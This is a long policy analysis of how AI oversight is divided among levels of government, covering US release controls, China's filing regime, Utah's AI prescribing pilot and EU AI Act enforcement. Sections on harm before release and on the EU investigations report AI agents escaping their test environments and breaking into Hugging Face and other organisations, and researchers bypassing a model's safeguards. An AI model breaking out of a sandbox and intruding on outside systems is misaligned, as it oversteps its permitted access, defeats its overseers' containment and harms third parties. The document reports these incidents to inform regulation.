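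Many governments couldn't run their own audits. Adan and colleagues looked at the roles of all ten members of the international network of AI institutes in its three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third test, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The records don't show whether either country wanted to. For a country that can't run its own audit, recognising somebody else's is the realistic alternative to having none. In return, it could ask for direct access to the model and the right to add its own tests.

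A recognised audit can also go out of date without the foreign government noticing. Suppose an auditor in California reports on a system in January, and an update removes a safeguard in March. The auditor may withdraw its finding within days, while a ministry elsewhere keeps relying on the January report. The recognition agreement would have to require the auditor to notify every government that accepted the audit.

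## Decisions about release, use and government operation

An audit changes little unless somebody can act on the result. For a model that recommends medicines, one authority may decide whether its developer can release it, another may decide whether a clinic can let it write prescriptions, and a public hospital that adopts it has to supervise its use on the wards. These responsibilities require different knowledge and powers, so one level of government need not hold them all.

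### The American framework for releases

The United States started building a federal procedure for releases in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these elements:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
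- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their weaknesses early.

The 30-day period covers the time before a model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no date for public release, so it does not prevent a model from staying with those partners indefinitely.

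The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The agencies may share results with developers, but the public can't see the threshold. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help an amateur make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licensing or permit requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the order as voluntary oversight without a licensing requirement.

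### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A week after the order, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model for general use and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls, and that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

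Commerce did not publicly identify a specific threat. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the letter to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

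More testing before the launch would probably not have prevented the dispute. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had warned that narrower methods would exist. But nobody had settled whether one narrow way around the safeguards justifies recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

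On July 1, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. It restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Because Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately, the next company doesn't know what the government will expect of it.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's parameters. Commerce has itself treated cloud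 computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation), so access gradually gives the technology away. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this is enough, because programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind. One customer-side challenge to the letter reached a federal court on June 23.

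### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

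Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, a case he makes most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together the steps let the administration determine what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the request, but the government had just taken a competitor's main product off the market. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

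The main reply is that the order creates no such power. Just Security adds that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. This is a good answer to the claim that developers legally need permission, but it doesn't help a company that would lose weeks of revenue before a court ruled.

Conner is right about the practical effect on these two companies, but the evidence comes from two episodes within a month, one of them a withdrawal after release, and neither shows what would happen to a developer that refused. "Licensing" is also a slightly too favourable description, because an ordinary licensing authority publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant appeal. In June 2026 developers faced the restrictions of a licence without these protections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticises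 the system as arbitrary and after the fact.

Secrecy has made this worse. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Writing for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

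Some critics of the episode want a proper licensing power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, and several bills in Congress would require approval before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that although the order rules out licensing, it provides a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a workable mandatory system would need.

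The Atlantic Council article proposes dividing AI oversight among three federal agencies. The testing centre CAISI would review models, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would supply information about threats. To suspend a product already in use, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send it to committees of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

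Fable was offline for only nineteen days, so the time limit would not have helped Anthropic. The written finding might have helped, because Commerce would have had to explain how a few known software flaws amounted to broad harm. But CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, and companies may tell it less if what they disclose can lead to a ban.

### China's filing system

China has had a release procedure since August 2023, and it splits the work between two levels of government. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly any popular chatbot, the provider must file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The procedure has four steps:

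1. The company assesses its service against a national standard, in force since November 2025.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with an account of its training data and safeguards.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, can test the service itself, and forwards the application.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision. If it approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

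A company that builds a product on another company's filed model usually needs only to register with the provincial office. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that by the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing and another 105 applications had registered locally.

The standard sets both a test method and a pass mark. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions about 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

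A company can't lawfully open such a service to the public until the CAC accepts its filing. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a registration process that turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over what AI products may output. The institute is arguing against a similar requirement in the United States, but the standard largely supports its description. The standard's 31 risks start with content that threatens state power or national unity, and most of them concern what a model generates rather than whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe.

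Chinese developers know much more about the test they face before release than American developers do. But China's clear procedure also enforces censorship, so publishing the criteria doesn't stop a government from misusing its power to approve releases for political ends. Developers and the public also need a court that can overrule the regulator.

### Which governments can control a release

The developer's home government has the most power over whether a model is available. One letter from the US federal government made a model unavailable worldwide within hours. A state could hardly have done the same, because it has no access to the NSA's classified tests and a state order with nationwide effects would soon end up in court.

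National control over model releases also affects customers abroad, who lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days because of a decision their governments had no part in. RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A government that controls releases can also ask developers for favours. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration could extract concessions from companies that need its approval, and Conner imagines a president holding back one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

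Every other government can still control supply to its own market, as China does, so a country that accepts less risk than the United States can refuse a model that Washington has approved. This works fairly well for models that run on the developer's servers, but much less well for open-weight models.

Governments that rely on the second gate need access to a model before its launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch only because Anthropic arranged it. If the unpublished American framework forbids such sharing, British testers would get the next model only when everyone else does. Any law that gives Washington power over releases should therefore expressly allow developers to share models with allied testing institutes before launch.

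### Utah's AI prescriptions

Once a model is on the market, its risks depend heavily on how people use it. The same model can draft a clinic's newsletter or choose a patient's medicine. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests grading each public-sector use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the field and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. A clinic can correct a newsletter, but it can't always undo a bad prescription. The national official who approved the model months earlier would not have known how the clinic would use it.

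A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator closer to the setting can control use. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state let a company called Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, starting on October 5. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

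| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The early stages can miss rare errors. If a physician finds no serious error in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/*n*. This limit is 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. An error that harms one patient in 5,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among the first 500.

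This is probably adequate for acne creams, where most mistakes mean irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, but it would be reckless for heart medicines. The right number of supervised patients depends on the drug, the patients and how quickly a pharmacist would notice a problem. A medical regulator can judge these factors, but a model tester usually can't.

In the United States, that regulator is mostly a state body. States license doctors and pharmacists, while the federal government decides which drugs need a prescription and regulates some medical software. Most of the harm from a bad pilot in Utah would also fall on patients there, and other states can wait for the results before deciding whether to copy it.

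The stages are based on patient numbers, but the software can change. If the company replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample may be the only safeguard against new faults. The physician's full review should restart after any major update. Utah can require this of the company that runs the service, but that company may rely on its model supplier to disclose the change, and a single state has less influence over a frontier developer than a national government.

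### Releasing a capability and approving an action

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) sets out a general version of this division. The developer, or whoever oversees it, should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because developers see the evidence first. The organisation using the model should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and will answer for the consequences.

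Suppose an AI agent at a law firm is about to send case documents to an outside expert. The developer can train the agent to be careful with confidential files, but the developer can't know whether the firm has approved this expert, whether the address is a personal account, or whether the client agreed. Wang makes the same argument about changes to a company's live computer systems and about temporary access rights.

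Wang compares control by developers with control by users on six criteria and rates user control better on all of them except spotting dangerous capabilities early. This is weak evidence for user control, because four of the criteria (consequences, context, record-keeping and working across several suppliers' software) describe what a business needs when it approves an action. Wang also acknowledges being close to one particular system for recording such approvals, which could bias the comparison.

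Wang has reasonable answers to two objections. The first is that developers may know about hidden faults that their customers can't see. Wang replies that developers should therefore have to disclose more, since a developer who knows about a fault still doesn't know who may receive a client's file. The second is that some customers are less careful than others, so Wang would have developers provide minimum safeguards for everyone. Where a case involves both a dangerous capability and a sensitive local decision, both sides would have to approve.

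Wang divides authority between companies and says little about levels of government. Oversight of AI use need not be local, because the regulator that knows a setting best may be national. Federal officials supervise American airlines and many banks, while states supervise doctors and insurers. Oversight of AI use should therefore go to whoever already oversees the activity, at whatever level that is. Those regulators then need a right to information from developers. In an IBM survey that Wang cites, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and their regulators are likely to have the same difficulty.

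### Government use of AI in thirty cases

People often can't avoid an AI system that a public body runs itself. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty cases, ten each from the federal, state and municipal levels, and sorts them by main purpose. "Control" systems detect violations, impose penalties, restrict access or monitor people. "Support" systems widen access to services, prevent problems or reduce paperwork. The paper classifies systems that do both by the function with the most direct consequences for the people affected.

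He concludes that federal AI mostly controls, state AI mixes the two and city AI mostly supports. The classifications in his own tables show a weaker pattern:

| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dedyaev did not choose the cases at random and does not present them as representative. Even in a random sample, a gap as large as five against two would arise by chance about a third of the time. Two of the ten state cases, from Colorado and Texas, are laws about AI rather than government-run systems. The federal control cases include the Postal Service's mail sorting, which does not seem coercive.

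Dedyaev argues that neither money, technology nor policy area fully explains the differences between levels of government. Policy area looks more important than he allows. The federal tax agency searches for fraud, New York State searches for false unemployment claims, and the city of Wilmington pursues unpaid water bills. These control systems do similar jobs at three levels. Federal AI may look more coercive mainly because borders and income tax are federal responsibilities.

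New York's labour department uses software that scores unemployment claims and can suspend or deny payment, often before an official has reviewed them. The state says this prevented more than $30 billion in fraudulent payments. But wrongly flagged claimants have limited ways to appeal and may not learn why they lost their money. Los Angeles County uses similar predictive methods to find people likely to become homeless and offers them help first. An error there leads to an unnecessary phone call or misses someone in need, but it doesn't stop anyone's income.

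At any level of government, the need for outside checks depends on what an AI system can take away from people. If a system can stop a payment, a person needs to make that decision before the money stops, and the recipient needs a quick appeal to somebody outside the agency. For a tool that helps firefighters write reports, having staff check the reports is probably enough.

Day-to-day supervision has to stay with the body that runs the system, because nobody else sees each decision. Cities are the least able to do it well. No city in the ten municipal cases built a complex system entirely by itself, and Dedyaev finds that cities often lack audits, public registers and formal appeals. States could employ auditors for their cities to share, and could write standard contracts that require suppliers to hand over data.

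### Publicly run AI

Governments could reduce their dependence on suppliers by running their own models. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that the public can use. Public AI could be a national agency, a basic service alongside private ones, or something like a library that helps people use several models.

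The best argument for government-built AI is that officials learn things by building AI that they can't learn by regulating it. A government with its own engineers is harder for a developer to mislead. Outside researchers could also study a public model more fully than a company's, and citizens would have a direct say in it through hearings or votes. A public service would guarantee basic access even if private companies raised prices or neglected a region.

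The biggest objection is that few people will use a public model that is much worse than the private ones. Vincent and colleagues accept this, though they think a weak model could still train officials and serve science. Switzerland provides an example. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, which they trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, that is

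6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a sixteenth of the amount at which the American state laws start to apply. A rich country can build a useful public model this way, but keeping up with the leading companies would cost far more.

Public AI also creates risks that regulation doesn't. A government that offers a model may be liable for its mistakes, and it has to prevent misuse while keeping access open. It may also be lenient with its own product. The agency that runs a public model should not audit it, and an auditor from another level of government would be more independent than one from the same level.

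The suitable level of government depends on whether the goal is to train a model or run an existing one. Only a large nation or a group of nations can realistically train a frontier model. A state or city can more cheaply run an open-weight model on shared computers, and California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster that could support such work. But officials learn less about how developers train models from running someone else's than from training their own.

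### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the incident in an investigation the following month.

A release gate would not have prevented the harm, which happened during testing. The June order lets developers talk to the federal government about models under development, but it doesn't let officials inspect how a company isolates its agents. Export controls can apply within a company, as they did to Anthropic's foreign employees, but they restrict who may use a model and don't keep an agent inside its test environment.

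California came closest, because SB 53's duties on internal use already applied to OpenAI. But a risk summary every three months is too slow to stop a test that goes wrong in hours. The act also defines critical safety incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so developers might not have to report a break-in that affected only computers. California sued OpenAI in November, which may make developers more careful, but the lawsuit came four months too late to help Hugging Face.

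An authority that could check the isolation before the test began would have been best placed to prevent the break-in. In the United States, laboratories must register with the federal government and pass an inspection before working with dangerous pathogens, whether or not they plan to sell anything. For AI, the developer's national government is again the most plausible candidate to make such checks, since it can hire specialists, share intelligence about threats and enter the company's premises under a single law.

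Rules on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities could backfire if they made the tests so burdensome that companies ran fewer of them. Inspectors should therefore approve the test facility and its safeguards, then let the company run individual tests there without seeking approval for each one.

States could still require prompt incident reports. After the summer's failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. A report would not have protected Hugging Face, but within days it could have led other developers running similar tests to check whether their own agents could escape.

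## Enforcement split between the European Union and its member states

The EU can supervise companies' compliance with its laws directly or indirectly. Under direct supervision, an EU body oversees the companies itself, as the European Commission does in competition cases. Under indirect supervision, each member state applies EU law through its own authorities, much as the German Länder carry out federal law. The EU usually relies on indirect supervision, partly because it has few officials of its own.

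The AI Act splits enforcement between the European Union and its member states. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose AI models. Member states supervise most AI systems, meaning products built with a model. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates systems on sale or in use and can order them off the market. Each must also name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors "notified bodies", the organisations, many of them private firms, that check certain high-risk systems before sale.

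Notified bodies have a fairly small role, checking some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. Companies that make hiring software assess it themselves. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, report concerns that notified bodies often outsource their work and depend on fees from the companies they assess. They also warn of "conformity shopping", where companies look for the country with the easiest check.

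### What moved to the AI Office in July 2026

Article 75 of the original *EU AI Act* already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Union's amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, went further in five ways:

1. The AI Office's power over these systems became exclusive, so national authorities can no longer bring their own cases under the Act.
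2. The power now also covers cases where one company in a corporate group makes the model and another makes the system.
3. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
4. Providers of high-risk systems in these categories report serious incidents to the AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's home country.
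5. If such a system needs an outside check before sale, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns a notified body to do it.

The fifth change partly addresses the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. A provider normally picks its notified body, but under this change the Commission picks it and can dismiss it for poor work, although the provider still pays.

The AI Office generally supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but national authorities supervise those used in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as some provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions. National authorities also supervise nearly all deployers, the users of these systems, because the AI Office supervises only deployers that belong to the provider's corporate group.

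A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Powers over models and powers over systems

The amending regulation gave the AI Office detailed powers over systems. The Office's powers over models come from the 2024 act and took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers over models as escalating from demanding documents, to evaluating the model, to requiring changes or even withdrawal from the market.

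| Power | General-purpose models | Systems the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Demand technical access | Yes, including source code | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Make a company's commitments binding | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for most breaches | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually the same |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

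A case about an AI system could begin with the AI Office opening an investigation and asking for documents. The Office may then enter the company's European offices, copy files, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether it is necessary. The AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the AI Office may make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, the AI Office can find a breach, order a remedy and impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

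For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, average daily turnover is €100 million, so the daily penalty could reach €5 million. A 3 percent fine could reach about €1.1 billion. The daily penalty would take 219 days to reach that amount, but it gives the company a reason to hand over a missing document quickly.

The AI Office can therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot but not how it trained the model, which is strange if the model is the more dangerous of the two. Technical access partly makes up for this limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, ask for the same access as the developer's employees, and require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings,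 if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Suppose an American developer trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it. A separate Irish company uses the same model to build a tool that sorts job applications.

| What or whom | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The model | AI Office |
| The developer's chatbot | AI Office |
| The Irish company's hiring tool | National market surveillance authority |
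| An employer that uses the hiring tool | National market surveillance authority |

In Ireland, the national authority for the hiring tool would probably be the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight* reports that the Irish government included the commission among fifteen authorities for the AI Act in September 2025. The Act's main duties for hiring tools begin only in December 2027, but some rules already apply. For example, if the tool interviews applicants by chat, it must tell them they are talking to an AI.

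Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The Irish authority can investigate the Irish company, but the cause may lie in the model, which the authority does not supervise. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Irish company can also complain about the developer through a channel the AI Office opened in August for companies that build on other firms' models.

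The division depends on ownership. If the American developer bought the Irish company, supervision of the tool would move from Ireland to Brussels, even though the software, the applicants and the risk of discrimination would be the same. Supervision would also move to Brussels if LinkedIn, a very large online platform, built the tool into its site.

The argument for this rule is that a single supervisor can examine the model and the product together, and the developer can't blame one for a fault in the other. But judging a hiring tool also takes knowledge of employment law and how companies recruit, which the Workplace Relations Commission has and the AI Office mostly lacks. For similar reasons, the amending regulation leaves medical devices and some financial systems with specialist national regulators. It probably should have made the same exception for hiring and education.

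### Design options for supervisors

Novelli and colleagues looked for "robust" arrangements, meaning ones that keep working by adapting when the technology or politics changes. They compared three options at each level.

| Level | Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A department of the Commission | Gives the Commission close control | Little independence from the Commission |
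| EU | A separate agency | More independence | May become isolated or drift from EU policy |
| EU | A Commission department working with one or more agencies | Balances control and independence | Needs coordination |
| National | A new AI agency | Attracts specialist staff | Slow to set up, and may lack knowledge of particular industries |
| National | An existing regulator | Already has staff and industry knowledge | May focus too narrowly on its own sector |
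| National | An AI "competence centre" inside an existing regulator | Combines AI specialists with industry knowledge | Hard to recruit technical staff |

They prefer the mixed option at EU level. For a country like Germany, they think a competence centre is most promising, perhaps within the banking regulator, since banks have used machine learning for decades and their supervisors have experience testing it.

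The EU chose the first option. The AI Office is part of the Commission department for digital policy, and it is supposed to help develop and spread trustworthy AI as well as enforce the Act. An official who promotes an industry may be reluctant to fine it. Novelli and colleagues suggest that an agency with its own legal identity, like the European Medicines Agency, might work better. They recognise that it could become isolated or hard to hold to account, so they suggest that the Commission keep enough specialists to check the agency's work.

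Novelli and colleagues also identify a gap in how disputes between national authorities are settled. Under EU data protection law, a board of national regulators can settle disputes between its members. This power mattered when other regulators thought Ireland's was interpreting the law too leniently for large technology companies. The equivalent board for AI can only advise. The amending regulation reduced the problem by moving supervision of many of the largest companies' products to Brussels, but left it in place for everything else. Novelli and colleagues were especially worried about facial recognition in countries where democracy is weakening, and national authorities still supervise its use by police there.

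### The comparison with bank supervision

Bank supervision in the euro area has a similar division. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the banks it classifies as significant, mainly those with assets above €30 billion and the largest ones in each country. These banks number a little over 110 and hold more than 80 percent of the sector's assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight.

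Governments created this system of bank supervision after the debt crisis showed that national supervisors had often been too lenient with their own large banks and that taxpayers in other countries could share the cost. Frontier AI has some of the same features. A few developers account for much of the risk, a failure can harm people in other countries, and a government may not want to be strict with a company it is proud of. But thousands of smaller companies build products on these models, and national authorities are better placed to know how people use those products.

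In other respects, the AI Act compares less well with banking supervision. The ECB's share of supervision depends mainly on a bank's size, while the AI Office's depends mostly on whether the same company made the model and the product. The AI Office would therefore supervise a small start-up's chatbot if the start-up had trained its own general-purpose model, but not a hiring tool that screens millions of people using another company's model. A better rule would also consider how many people a system affects and how badly it could harm them.

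The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank when a national authority is doing the job badly. The AI Office has no equivalent power over a hiring tool that a national authority neglects. The Commission can take the member state to court, but that takes years and doesn't directly protect job applicants.

Bank and AI supervision are also funded differently. Banks pay annual fees that cover the ECB's supervision, which cost more than €600 million in 2024. AI developers pay no such fee. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company in cases of noncompliance, but routine supervision relies on the Commission's budget. A fee on the largest developers would fund that supervision and cost them very little.

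The AI Office could easily adopt the ECB's practice of mixed teams, in which ECB officials lead the team for each large bank and national supervisors supply many of its members. The amending regulation already lets the AI Office use national investigators if their authority agrees, so the Office could bring Irish employment specialists into a case about a developer's hiring tool.

### Staff for the models

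The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers over models began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other reports put the number between 35 and about 40, in an AI Office of 140 to 145. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, but these may be the unit's existing staff, since a late September count still put the unit at about 40.

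Hiring has been slow. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes this largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which have to compete with salaries at AI companies. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

Stein and colleagues allowed up to a dozen people for a single threat when they estimated public audit staff. The Commission has singled out four threats: chemical, biological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. A dozen people for each would be 48, not counting staff to read companies' documents or prepare legal cases. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030.

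A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, and the Commission can appoint independent evaluators to test a model on its behalf. The Commission has to consider any contracts these evaluators had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. This rule is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

The unit has at least started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Checking whether the answers are true takes much more staff time than sending the requests.

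### Late national authorities

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list of national contact points by March 2026. In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine states that had named both kinds of authority, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had named neither.

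Little had improved by November. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had no authority, and ten others had made only preliminary decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against the late states.

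The lack of national authorities is less harmful than it looks because the high-risk rules are delayed until December 2027, but bans on certain practices and the duty to disclose a chatbot already apply. If an independent company's hiring tool in Slovakia does not disclose that it is an AI, no Slovak authority is in place to enforce that duty. Missing authorities also weaken the AI Office, which relies on them to report suspected breaches and help with inspections. People can complain to the AI Office directly, but only about the systems it supervises.

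### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test will probably concern the AI agents that escaped during testing in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, which gave the model real internet access instead of a simulation.

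According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly in January. Officially, it has only asked for information and is studying the replies, which arrived on November 24.

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without meeting the rules for finished products. If an accident in a test could bring a fine of 3 percent of turnover, developers might be less willing to disclose it.

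In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is awkward because a duty to contain a model is of little use if it starts only after the model has escaped.

Article 55 provides a better argument. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. Including development would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The lawyers would reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and then requires the provider to look back at how the model was developed.

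The case may depend on the simpler question of whether each tested version was already on sale in the EU. If it was, an exemption for testing before release would not cover it. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. The question also applies to each version of Claude involved. For a model that was never released, the Commission would have to win the argument about Article 55, and the Court of Justice might need to settle it.

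### Critics of centralisation and of weak enforcement

Some critics think Brussels has too much power. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned in August that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission might therefore enforce the Act leniently against a developer to protect a trade deal. But a single member state would be even easier to pressure, particularly one that hosts the developer's European headquarters. Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the delays and inconsistency of data protection, where authorities in 27 countries share the work.

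Centralized enforcement could also leave some risks neglected, because a single office sets the priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks are in the news. This is a real danger because the AI Office has about 36 people and can't cover everything. Once national authorities are in place, they could pay more attention to discrimination and privacy, at least for the systems they still supervise.

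ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, favours a central EU authority, while Estonia is late in setting up its national one. A small country has good reason to avoid building a team of AI specialists for a few cases a year, but it could share specialists with its neighbours and leave decisions about schools and employers to officials who know the language and the local law.

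*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was weaker than he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-changing technology.

According to Christoph, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It issued no fines in the first year, yet platforms began to take the law more seriously. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore weak evidence of failure. The comparison is limited, though, because the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of competition cases.

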